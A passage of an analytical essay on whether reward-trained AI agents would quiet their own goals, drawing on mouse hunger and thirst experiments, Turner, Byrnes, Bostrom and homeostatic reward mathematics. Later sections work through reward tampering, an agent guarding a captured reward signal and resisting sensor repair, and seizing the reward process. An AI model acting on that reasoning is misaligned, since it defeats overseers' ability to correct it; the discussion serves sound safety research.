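In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to activate the hunger neurons of well-fed mice for up to an hour, and provided food only after turning the light off. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of light raised food intake over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and the effect persisted when the food came half an hour after the light. Hunger apparently builds up elsewhere in the brain and continues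 after the activity of these neurons has ended.

This later phase of hunger makes food attractive. Mice in the same laboratory came to prefer a flavour they had initially liked less if AgRP activation had ended just before they ate it. Betley and colleagues had found almost the opposite, but their mice had eaten the gel while the cells were still active.

Chen and colleagues then let well-fed mice control the light. Each lever press activated the AgRP neurons for five seconds, and there was food in the cage. The mice pressed repeatedly, ate, and pressed again. They ate about 1.5 grams in a session, compared with 0.4 grams when the lever did nothing. They still pressed when the experimenters took the food away, but a second group, which had learned about the lever in a cage without food, hardly pressed it.

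So the mice worked for hunger because they had learned that it went with better meals, not because they enjoyed it for its own sake. Of the AgRP results, this is the hardest to reconcile with Hull's theory, because comfortable animals deliberately raised their own drive. Each of these groups had only six mice, but the result is more convincing because the opposite experiment failed. When Chen and colleagues gave other mice a lever that turned the cells off for 20 seconds, those mice did not learn to use it, just as Betley and colleagues had reported.

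The sight of food quiets AgRP neurons, which sense hunger, only briefly. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that their activity stays low only if signals from the gut and the body indicate that calories have arrived. A gel without calories does not suppress it for long. A mouse has few ways to reduce its hunger without taking in calories, which may be part of why animals usually deal with hunger by eating.

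Reed and colleagues also found the best evidence that animals can learn from a fall in hunger alone. They used light to activate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice, put the mice in a distinctive box with no food, and turned off the light after ten minutes. Later, with the light off throughout, these mice ate more breakfast cereal in that box than in another familiar one. Mice whose light had stayed on for the whole first visit did not. Silencing the neurons of fasted mice while they were in the box had the same effect. The effect depended on the mice experiencing the drop in hunger in the box.

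Being hungry in a place is not enough to make a mouse eat there later when it is full. Without food or an experimenter's light, a hungry mouse's AgRP activity does not fall, so the mouse gets no relief to learn from. *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning*, which reports an earlier experiment with a similar design, attributes such eating mainly to the reward of food. The mice in Reed's experiments also learned something odd from Hull's point of view. Relief in the box later made them eat there when they had no need to, so the box acted more like a food cue than a means of escape from hunger.

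### Thirst comes closer to Hull

Mice will work to turn off thirst. Berridge discusses an experiment in which activating certain cells in the hypothalamus made mice drink. The mice also learned to press a lever that stopped the activation for 20 seconds at a time. They kept pressing throughout half-hour sessions, and pressed more when the stimulation was stronger. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* states the same conclusion in its title. Negative reinforcement strengthens behavior that ends an unpleasant state.

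This animal learns to lower goal pressure directly, without water as a reward. This is the closest result in this research to the quieting that the Lebowski theorem predicts, and it is just what Hull would have expected.

Thirst also differs from hunger in its timing. When Chen and colleagues activated a related group of thirst cells for an hour, then stopped and offered water, the mice drank no more than usual. They drank heavily only while the cells were active. In this respect thirst acts like a continuous push, which fits the finding that mice want the thirst to stop.

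Berridge is not persuaded, because artificial stimulation can be far stronger or more regular than natural thirst, and the mice may have disliked that. Gentler stimulation might still make them drink without being unpleasant, and they might even seek it, as rats sought the current that made them eat. The history of the electrode experiments makes this suspicion reasonable, but the experiments that would test it have not been done, so for now the thirst results favour drive reduction.

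These results are weaker evidence of what a thirsty animal would choose. Light kept the mice's thirst cells active, so drinking could not have relieved them in the usual way, and only the lever worked. A stricter test would give naturally thirsty mice both water and a lever that silences their thirst cells, and see which they use.

### Need and motivation as separate signals

Two later studies help to explain how hunger can be unpleasant and yet make animals seek food so eagerly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, start from drive-reduction theory but split drive into two quantities. Need is the present shortage of energy, adjusted for what the animal expects to happen next:

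need = current deficit + predicted change in the deficit

Food within reach makes the predicted change negative, so need falls before the animal eats. Motivation builds up from need over time and slowly leaks away, and the animal acts when motivation passes a threshold.

Suppose need adds 5 units of motivation per second and the leak removes 1. After ten seconds, motivation reaches 40. If need then drops to zero because the mouse has reached the food, motivation falls by 1 unit per second. With a threshold of 20, the mouse keeps eating for another 20 seconds. In the researchers' simulations, an animal that acted on need alone was slow to get food, because the impulse to act weakened as the food came closer.

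Kim and colleagues then looked for need and motivation in the brain. AgRP activity behaved like need. It fell when a hungry mouse set out for food, and it rose when a door shut the mouse off from the food or when the mouse gave up on a tray it couldn't reach. Activity in another group of cells, in the lateral hypothalamus, behaved like motivation, rising as the mouse went for the food and dropping when it gave up. When the experimenters activated each group for ten seconds, the mice kept eating after the AgRP stimulation ended but stopped as soon as stimulation of the lateral hypothalamic cells ended.

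Each test used only four to six mice, and the model is more about when an animal acts than what rewards it. It keeps Hull's idea that a bodily deficit ultimately leads to action. But motivation in the model starts to build only when the animal has access to a particular target, a condition that is absent from Hull's theory but consistent with Toates's.

Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, traced the connection between AgRP neurons, which drive hunger, and dopamine. Activating these neurons in mice did not by itself produce a sustained rise in dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, but it made the rise much larger than usual when the mice then received food. If the food was new to them, the response was modest at first and grew with experience. The same activation reduced the dopamine response to cocaine,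 so it did not increase the response to every reward.

Part of the explanation is that hunger reduces the inhibition of dopamine cells. After AgRP activation, these cells received about half as many inhibitory signals, which probably made them more responsive. Silencing the AgRP neurons of hungry mice markedly reduced the dopamine response to food.

The timing of the dopamine also mattered. When Bacharach and colleagues suppressed dopamine cells for the first five minutes after food appeared, the mice ate less over the next half hour. Suppressing the cells between the tenth and fifteenth minutes made no difference. When they suppressed the cells only as a mouse approached the food, it approached just as often but ate less.

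This is close to a physical version of the Bindra-Toates rule, because need has little effect on dopamine until food appears, and then amplifies the response to it. Bacharach and colleagues argue that this pattern also reconciles the earlier AgRP experiments. Hunger is unpleasant when there is nothing to eat, as Betley and colleagues found, but it also makes eating more rewarding, which is why the mice in Chen's experiments were willing to turn hunger on.

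### What is left of drive theory

Hull was right that needs can be unpleasant and that animals can learn from having them relieved. Mice prefer flavours and places associated with a fall in hunger, and they will work to pause artificially induced thirst. Berridge summarised the older evidence as showing that drive reduction is "surprisingly impotent as a reward by itself". That summary now needs an exception for thirst and a qualification for hunger.

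Drive reduction still fails as a general theory. Relief cannot be the source of all reward if well-fed mice will press a lever to become hungry. Much of the effect of need also comes from making food, water or salt more attractive, rather than simply pushing the animal to act. Modern theories include relief without making all motivation depend on it. For instance, *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines motivational states as those in which an animal acts to obtain a reward or avoid a punisher, and treats relief as what follows when a punisher ends or fails to arrive.

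Mice did not learn to press a lever that only switched off their hunger, although hungry mice readily learn to press one for food. This is the most damaging finding for the argument that capable agents would quiet themselves, because that argument depends on relief being worth the same however it comes about. Thirst is the exception, which suggests that a sufficiently unpleasant drive can make an animal work for relief alone. Whether an agent would quiet itself may therefore depend on whether its unmet goals act on it more like thirst or more like an appetite for something it can see.

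## What the animal record predicts for agents trained by reward

Experiments on feeding, curiosity, sex and addiction contradicted the idea that these behaviors all depend on relief. The Lebowski theorem therefore loses the support of the animal record, which had been the best evidence that learners in general seek relief. If all four behaviors had depended on relief, it would have been reasonable to expect artificial learners to seek it too, and a capable one would then have had a motive to quiet its goals.

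The animal experiments weaken one argument for expecting agents to quiet their own goals, but they don't show that quieting is unlikely. Suppose someone thinks quieting has a 90 per cent chance in an agent that seeks relief and a 10 per cent chance in any other agent. If she thinks a future AI system has an 80 per cent chance of seeking relief, she should put the chance of quieting at 74 per cent. If the experiments lower her 80 per cent to 20, she should put it at 26. She learns almost nothing from them about the 10 per cent chance, which covers every other reason an agent might have to stop.

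Concluding from animals that AI agents will probably stay busy requires three further premises. Reward has to act on an artificial agent roughly as it acts on an animal. Whatever kept the animals busy, such as food cues and curiosity, has to come from learning by reward in general, not from something peculiar to evolved brains. The pattern also has to hold in agents that can read and edit their own code.

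### Dopamine and prediction error

The best evidence that reward acts similarly on animals and machines comes from dopamine. In many reinforcement-learning methods, the agent predicts how much reward is coming and learns from its mistakes:

prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

Suppose a light always comes before 10 units of reward, and the agent corrects its prediction by a tenth of the error each time. It starts by predicting 0, so the first error is 10 and the prediction rises to 1. The next error is 9, and the prediction rises to 1.9. After twenty trials the prediction is about 8.8. If the reward then doesn't come, the error is −8.8 and the prediction starts to fall.

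Dopamine cells behave much like this. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from them in monkeys and found that they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light reliably came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, they briefly stopped firing when it was due. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (2018), Herd, Read and colleagues liken human motivation to reinforcement learning for similar reasons. They say that part of the brain detects that the body has got something it needed, such as food, and releases dopamine, which makes the actions that led there more likely in similar circumstances.

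Hull's habits grow by a similar rule but never weaken, whereas a prediction falls whenever the reward is smaller than predicted, which fits the slowdown in Crespi's rats. More importantly for whether agents would quiet their own goals, the reward in the prediction-error formula is a number that can stand for a fall in hunger, a sweet taste or a point in a video game, so a learner of this kind need not have any drive to reduce.

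The parallel has limits. A simple prediction-error learner would have avoided the salt lever that the salt-starved rats approached at once. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to predict that a plan will lead to eating salt, while a separate system, which gets its information directly from the body, sets the value of salt at that moment. An artificial agent with a single learned prediction of reward has no such second system, and its reward signal affects behaviour only by changing the policy.

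### Where animals and AI systems differ

Bach's point that evolution selects against those who hack their own rewards applies to animals in general. Tomasik argues that if a drug is common enough where a species lives, evolution will eventually favour animals that do not find it very rewarding. He explains boredom in a similar way. Extra food is worth less to an animal's survival than the first meal, so it should also be less rewarding. A learner that never got bored might exploit one source of reward until it died of exhaustion or thirst, as some of Olds's rats nearly did.

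AI systems have no such ancestry. Developers do retrain or discard systems they catch cheating, which is selection of a sort, but it works only on the cheating they notice.

Animals also have little access to their own reward circuits. Tomasik observes that a person running from a predator cannot decide to believe that she is relaxing on a beach, because the parts of the brain that make decisions have no direct connection to the ones that store beliefs. People have to change their beliefs indirectly, for instance by joining a cult whose members they expect to persuade them. An AI system with permission to edit files might be able to make such changes much more directly.

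An animal can't satisfy its needs permanently, because its body keeps producing them. A rat that has eaten is hungry again by evening. If a program deletes one of its instructions, the instruction stays deleted, so quieting a goal could last much longer in an AI system than in an animal. But a program has no hunger or thirst to begin with, and anyone who expects it to seek relief has to explain what it would be relief from.

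The remaining difference, which counts against wireheading, is that food goes on rewarding a rat all its life, while most language models receive no reward once they are deployed. If a deployed model altered its old reward function, the model itself would not change, because its training is over. It might still behave as though reward were coming, as Bengio and colleagues assume, but that depends on what it learned to aim for.

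Ordinary animal behaviour is therefore a poor guide to an AI system that can reach its own reward signal. The self-stimulating rats are a better guide, because they could also reach their own reward signal and evolution had not prepared them for it.

### Whether trained agents come to want reward

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, thinks the word "reward" has misled people by suggesting something that an agent enjoys and wants. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he proposes "cognition-updater" instead. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations just before it, which were mostly about trash and cans. Later the AI learns about the button and what it does. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more, but nothing in its training has made that appealing.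 If it has come to care about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because an AI devoted to pressing the button would put away no trash.

Turner argues that agents trained by reward need not want reward. Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but it selects just as strongly for everything that goes with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly want other things.

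Some theorems also guarantee that certain learning methods will find the behaviour with the highest reward. Turner points out that a person whose brain had such a guarantee would have to cross the world to take cocaine if it were rewarding enough. The guarantee does not hold for real agents because they do not try every possible action, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

Turner limits the argument to model-free methods, which adjust a policy directly without requiring the agent to plan with a model of the world. He has not worked out how it applies to language models, which learn from large amounts of text before they receive any reward. He also expects capable agents to have some weaker interest in reward, and he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza, with no actual pizza, over pizza that gave them no pleasure. If an agent presses the button early in training,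 reward will reinforce pressing it, so Turner advises keeping the button out of the agent's reach until it understands the consequences. Olds's rats had no such understanding when they first encountered their pedal, and they behaved as Turner's account would predict.

Byrnes comes to a similar view of agents that do plan ahead. He pictures a "little demon" inside the agent's head that edits its desires. If the agent values something at 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. The demon follows simple rules without understanding the desires. It could make the agent desire reward itself, but Byrnes gives reasons to think that other things will usually get the credit. Credit tends to go to what came slightly before the reward, and the reward signal comes too late for that. Credit also tends to go to whatever predicts the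 reward first. A child who learns early on that sweets are good predicts the reward correctly from then on. When she later learns that sweets cause certain signals in her brain, the demon has no error left to correct, so she does not start craving the signals.

Byrnes therefore expects a weak pull toward wireheading, meaning that the agent prefers more reward, all else being equal. He thinks a strong pull, where reward is all the agent cares about, is less likely. Even a weak pull would be enough to make the agent tamper with its reward if it could do so without giving up anything else it wanted. But if the agent wants things that take work, and tampering would end the work, it may have to give up a lot.

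Tomasik thinks wireheading may be uncommon because most agents are either too simple to work out how to do it or clever enough to see what they would lose. The clever ones have to judge an action by what they want before they take it, not by what they will want afterwards. Tomasik illustrates this with a version of the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment, in which the machine would make people believe that they, their families and the world were all perfectly happy.

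Suppose a mother cares about her own happiness, plus half the happiness of each of her two children. She is at 5 and the children are at 8, so her total is 5 + 4 + 4 = 13. Inside the machine she would be at 10 and believe that the children were too, so she would think the total was 20. But the real children would have to manage without her. If their happiness fell to 2 each, the total by her present standards would be 10 + 1 + 1 = 12, less than the current 13, so she stays out.

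Tomasik is tentative about all this, and mentions having heard of AI systems that did wirehead. His division also leaves out agents that are clever enough to find the shortcut but judge actions only by the reward they will bring. Herd and colleagues worry more about these agents. They imagine a safe implant that would keep a person in ecstasy. Someone who decides by her present goals refuses it because those goals would go unmet, while someone who decides by total future reward accepts. Herd and colleagues are not convinced that deciding by present goals is complete protection. People have learned that new sources of pleasure tend to be worth having, so the implant may appeal to them even by their present standards.

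Other researchers think that training may well produce agents that aim at reward. The main argument, given by Kokotajlo (2025) in *AI Goals Forecast*, is that an agent that aims at anything else will sometimes face a training task where pursuing that aim gets it less reward, and training will then push it toward caring more about reward. For a sufficiently capable agent, the best way to get reward is to try to get it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward is a simple goal, and that an agent with this goal can see directly why it should do well in training.

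Kokotajlo also gives reasons for doubt. The conflicts may be too rare to matter before training ends, and few people are obsessed with their own reward, with heroin addicts perhaps the closest example. It is also unclear what a reward-seeking agent would do when no reward was coming. It might go on doing whatever training would have rewarded. Kokotajlo and two colleagues each estimated the chance that reward would feature prominently among the goals of an imagined AI system able to replace human research engineers. The three had worked through the same arguments and still answered 50, 20 and 5 per cent, so nobody should be very confident about this.

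Watching an agent in training may not reveal what motivates it. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an agent that wants reward, one with a collection of learned habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. They could still behave very differently once deployed.

Wanting reward would not make an agent idle either. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on AI systems that might fake good behaviour during training, agrees with Bengio and colleagues that reward-seeking agents would plausibly try to seize control of the reward process. Herd and colleagues warn that a system that rewires its own motivation might eliminate humans to prevent interference. These writers disagree about whether a trained agent would want reward, but none of them expects the idle agent that the Lebowski theorem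 predicts.

### Keeping goals and revising them

Turner's trash-collecting AI and Tomasik's mother both protect what they want now. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that most capable agents would do the same. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This is the most direct argument against the idea that agents would quiet a goal by dropping it, and it doesn't depend on evidence from animals. If it is right, greater capability makes quieting less likely, because a more capable agent is better at predicting what would happen if it lost its goals.

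Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or because others care what its goals are. It might discard part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter. It might also have goals about its own goals, such as a wish to become more compassionate. An agent that wished to be free of wants would have a strong reason to quiet its other goals, and Bach's monk may be best described as an agent of this kind.

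Bostrom also dislikes the term "AI drives", which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used for tendencies such as self-preservation, because it suggests that these tendencies tug at an AI the way psychological drives do at people. Most people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would normally call this a drive. If an artificial agent's unmet goal works the same way, it gives the agent a reason to act but no thirst-like discomfort to relieve.

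Philosophers disagree about how strong the case for keeping goals is. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow finds that decision theory gives agents a bias toward preserving their desires but doesn't guarantee that they will. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can drop a goal without failing to take the means to its ends. Suppose that on Monday a cleaning robot deletes its instruction to remove stains, and on Tuesday it passes a stain without cleaning it. It no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing at anything it is trying to do.

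One can answer that on Monday the robot still had the goal and knowingly did something that would leave the stain in place. This seems right if the robot cared on Monday about how the floor would look on Tuesday. If its goal was only to follow whatever instruction it had at the time, deleting the instruction did not conflict with that goal. Either way, Southan, Ward and Semler are arguing about what is rational, and an agent that can drop its goals without being irrational still needs a reason to do so.

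An agent might also change its goals while trying to serve them. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, imagines a helpful language model that is sorting product reviews. It keeps track of its work by reasoning about the purpose of each step. It is sorting the reviews to evaluate the product, which a user asked it to do. It may then reason about why it does what users ask. Its training has left this unclear, so it has to work out an answer. It might decide that its goal is simply to follow instructions, or that preventing harm matters most and it should force people to be safe.

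Herd's argument weakens the case for stable goals, but it gives little support to the idea that agents would quiet their goals. The model in his example tries to understand its goals better, not to get relief from them, and most of the conclusions he lists would keep it active. He also thinks that an agent might settle on an interpretation and then protect it from further change. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly tested what happens when language models reason about their goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names reflection as the most important thing that model leaves out. Arguments about what training selects for may therefore be least reliable for agents that think for a long time.

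### Four predictions

If reward acts on artificial agents roughly as it does on animals, then, allowing for the differences, four things should happen when people train and test these agents.

1. Agents are drawn to what preceded reward, and not to the absence of pressure. Rats ran toward sweet tastes and food cues, and Turner and Byrnes both expect training to strengthen whatever an agent was doing or thinking about just before reward arrived. For example, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention an agent that received reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level and learned to run right. Tampering can become attractive in the same way, if the agent has tampered before and reward followed. The prediction would fail if agents regularly sought out states with no unmet goal, even though such states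 had never led to reward.

2. Agents that capture their reward signal stay active. Olds's rats kept pressing, and an agent that cares about future reward has to keep its access to it. This is a prediction about agents that can still gain or lose something. If an agent had already secured all the reward it could ever get, its interest in reward would give it no reason to do one thing rather than another, and animal experiments offer little guidance about what it would do next.

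3. Exploration without need appears only where training supplied a reason for it. Here AI agents should differ from animals. A well-fed monkey takes puzzles apart, probably because curiosity helped its ancestors, but an artificial agent has no such inheritance. Its designers may give it extra reward for finding new things, or it may pick up the habit from tasks where looking around paid off. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI system could acquire something like curiosity or boredom in this way, since learning is often useful and repetitive situations are often traps. Without such training, an agent may well do nothing once its task is finished. That would not count as quieting, because it would have reached its goal.

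4. Quieting appears where reward is built as relief, or where stopping ends losses. Mice learned to press a lever that turned off artificial thirst, and designers can put an agent in a similar position. A homeostatic reward, defined as the fall in an agent's distance from a set of desired internal levels, makes relief rewarding by construction. Metoyer gave agents such a reward along with an action that reset their needs. Penalties can have a similar effect without any internal needs. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step costs a point, and finishing earns 10 points. An agent that completes the task ends up with −10, while one that can quit after a single step ends up with −1. Training will favour quitting, whether or not anything in the agent resembles discomfort.

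## The mathematics of reward as relief

We can check the last of these predictions on paper by writing Hull's idea into a reward signal and working out which policy gets the most reward. Depending on the details, the best policy may be to do the task, tamper with the signal or stop.

### Reward as a fall in distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's theory into a reward for reinforcement learning. They describe the body as a set of quantities, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a desired level called its set point. Drive is the overall distance between the present levels and the set points. The reward for an event is the amount by which it lowers that distance:

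reward = drive before − drive after

An event that raises drive has a negative reward, which acts as a punishment.

Suppose an agent's drive starts at 10, and three meals bring it down to 7, then 4, then 0. The total reward is

(10 − 7) + (7 − 4) + (4 − 0) = 10 − 0 = 10

The 7 and the 4 each appear once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. However many steps there are, only the ends survive:

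total reward = starting drive − final drive

Drive cannot fall below zero, so the agent can never collect more total reward than the drive it started with. It gains nothing by making itself hungry in order to eat again, because raising drive from 0 to 5 gives a reward of −5 and lowering it back to 0 gives +5. This rules out farming reward by repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up.

The cap does not discourage tampering. An agent that could reset its own reading of drive from 10 to 0 would collect the full reward of 10 in one step and then have nothing left to earn. The harmless version of the Lebowski theorem describes this agent. Metoyer tested a capped reward of this kind on small simulated agents.

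### Why later relief has to count for less

Because the sum telescopes, an agent that lets its drive climb from 10 to 15 before eating also earns 10 in total, as does one that stays hungry for a year and then eats. This is a problem because an animal indifferent among these options would soon die.

Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90 per cent of its size, and a reward two steps later for 81 per cent.

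| Level of drive at each step | Total without discounting | Total with a discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 10 | 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 10, 15, 0 | 10 | −5 + 0.9 × 15 = 8.5 |
| 10 for ever | 0 | 0 |

To see why this works in general, write γ for the discount and *D*₀, *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on for the successive levels of drive. The total is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

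The agent loses the whole of *D*₁ in the first bracket and gets back only γ*D*₁ in the second, so (1 − γ)*D*₁ is left over as a cost. The same happens to every later level, and the total becomes

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The agent can't change the drive it starts with, so it can raise its total only by shrinking the second bracket, which sums all its future drive, with more weight on the near future. The policy that earns the most reward therefore also keeps the agent's needs closest to their set points. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point, and the algebra also works for a path that never ends if drive stays bounded. Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero, so time spent hungry doesn't lower the total, which is why the first three rows of the table tie.

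In one analogy, the agent is someone who has an hour to walk from a drop-off point on a hill to a pickup point, and height stands for drive. If each metre down earns a point and each metre up loses one, every route has the same score. If earlier metres count for more than later ones, the best route goes straight to the bottom and stays there until it is time to climb to the pickup.

In their original model, an agent at its set point has no reason to do anything else. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that the agent's internal state stays fixed while it is idle, so it has to reach the set point only once. They instead let its internal levels drift, as happens in a living body. In a later version by Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic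 Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, the simulated agent moves around a square containing two resources, uses up what it has eaten, and has to rest when it gets tired. Drift keeps such an agent busy, but its reward is still capped, because once it is at its set point it can only limit its losses.

### What this repairs in Hull

Animals sometimes act before they have a need, which Hull's theory struggled to explain. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the rats' temperature dropped markedly. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

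The rats had learned to warm themselves at the cue, when they were not cold. Warming moved them away from their set point, so on Hull's theory it should have been a punishment. In the homeostatic model, a small deviation now prevents a larger one later, and the simulated agents also learned to accept the smaller deviation.

The model also replaces Hull's general drive, which was supposed to strengthen every habit. In one version of Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an animal with two needs has

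drive = √(hunger⁴ + thirst⁴)

For an animal that isn't hungry, a sip that lowers thirst from 2 to 1 lowers drive from 4 to 1, a reward of 3. If the animal's hunger is 10, the same sip gives a reward of about 0.07. A large need makes everything unrelated to it less rewarding. This fits Harlow's experiments, in which hunger seemed to interfere with the monkeys' puzzle-solving.

The model needs an extra assumption to explain why food through a tube is such a poor reward. Because digestion is slow, Keramati and Gutkin assume the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a mouthful will reduce drive, and bases the reward on that estimate. They apply this to an experiment by David McFarland, in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the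 other. Only the first group learned to use the yellow key. But when animals got water by both routes, they stopped after a certain total amount, regardless of the route.

On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect calories. Taste and smell can't fully explain reward, though, because Miller and Kessen's rats learned something from milk they never tasted.

The repair also changes what the theory predicts about shortcuts. If reward depends on an estimate of relief, an agent can be rewarded without any relief when something distorts the estimate. As Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge, the proof that reward-seeking keeps needs near their set points then fails, because it requires the estimate to be right on average.

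### What it leaves open

Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards with a bodily system to regulate them, and leave novelty and social rewards as a future challenge. Butler's monkeys at their window are therefore as much of a problem for their theory as for Hull's. They also make a concession to model overeating, adding a fixed bonus for very tasty food to the relief it brings. Their simulated agents then eat past the set point and settle above it. The cap no longer holds, because an agent collects the bonus at every meal regardless of its drive.

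Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, extend the idea to goals unrelated to the body. They observe that nature doesn't hand out points as a video game does, so animals must work out their own rewards. They propose that people acquire set points for things like financial stability and professional status, and feel rewarded as they get closer to them. For example, a student decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, rather than searching through every possible future for the most rewarding one.

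In an experiment by Juechems and others, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. They gave roughly equal weight to the number of animals on offer and to the imbalance in their zoo. This is modest support for the idea of reward as relief, since people earned more by keeping the numbers balanced. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that "liking" alone drives some behaviour, such as buying shoes on impulse or sneaking another bite of dessert.

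If any goal can be a set point, an agent could also collect the reward by moving the set point closer to itself, which shrinks the distance just as much as moving toward the set point. A student who decides that she never really wanted to be a lawyer reduces the distance to zero, just as one who qualifies does. Whether she should count this as a reward depends on which goal she uses to measure the distance. Dropping the old goal is the easiest way to get relief if she uses the new one, but it achieves nothing if she uses the old one. Keramati and Gutkin's proof holds the set point fixed, so we cannot use it to determine which goal a real agent would measure against.

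### A captured signal is worth defending

Most rewards in reinforcement learning have no cap of this kind. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has captured a signal that gives it 1 unit of reward per step. If nobody could ever take the signal away, its value would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that the agent loses the signal for good. Each step then counts for 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the one before, and the signal is worth

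1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50

If the agent can cut the chance of loss to 0.1 per cent, the value rises to

1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 91

The agent should be willing to give up to about 40 units, in effort or lost reward, for this protection. The best policy may therefore be to tamper and then guard the result for a long time.

Cutting the risk again, to 0.01 per cent, raises the value to about 99. The gains get smaller but never reach zero, and an agent with nothing better to do might pursue them indefinitely. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, call this entrenchment and show that it can happen even when a goal has a limit. Their example is an AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it may be 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded, but it can still raise that figure by counting again or making more, so it keeps using resources.

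An agent that seeks only relief loses nothing if people switch it off, so it has no reason to resist that, but it does have a reason to resist repair. Suppose it has reset its drive from 10 to 0. If people repair its sensor, its drive jumps back to 10, which is a punishment of 10. With a 1 per cent chance of a permanent repair at each step, its expected loss is about 5 units. Cutting the chance to 0.1 per cent reduces the loss to about 0.9. Turning itself off would be better still, because nobody could then restore its drive.

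### When stopping is the best policy

A penalty for each step can also make quitting the best policy, but adding a constant to the reward for each step can reverse this. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 and a goal 15 steps away gives a reward of 10. An agent that continues to the goal ends up with 10 − 15 = −5, while one that quits at once gets 0. If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, the penalty disappears and continuing to the goal yields 10. If the designer adds 2 instead, the agent gains 1 with every step and does best by never reaching the goal.

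| Reward for each step | Quit at once | Go straight to the goal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −5 | Quit |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Reach the goal |
| +1 | 0 | 25 | Keep walking and avoid the goal |

The goal is worth the same in each row, and only the constant added to each step differs. If every run had to last exactly 20 steps, adding 1 to each step's reward would add 20 to every policy's total and leave their ranking unchanged. The constant matters when the agent controls how long it runs, because it then rewards or penalizes each extra step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states the same rule for tasks in general.

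A designer can get the constant wrong without noticing. Developers often use a program to infer a reward function from people's choices, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that such data can leave the constant undetermined, so chance decides whether the learned reward favors finishing the task. One remedy is to treat the time after the task ends as endless steps with a reward of 0, which gives the rewards during the task a fixed point of comparison.

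The effect also appears in practice. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports on agents that learned by imitating demonstrations. Agents whose rewards were always positive failed to learn the task, and every run lasted until time ran out. Those whose rewards were always negative ended their runs sooner, and in a setting with several ways to end a run, they completed the task less often than agents with neutral rewards.

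*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a more general version for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its world works. It defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing, and shows that this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome and the agent avoids it. Shifting the range down by 1, so that rewards run from −1 to 0, makes death the best possible outcome, and the agent takes the first certain opportunity to die.

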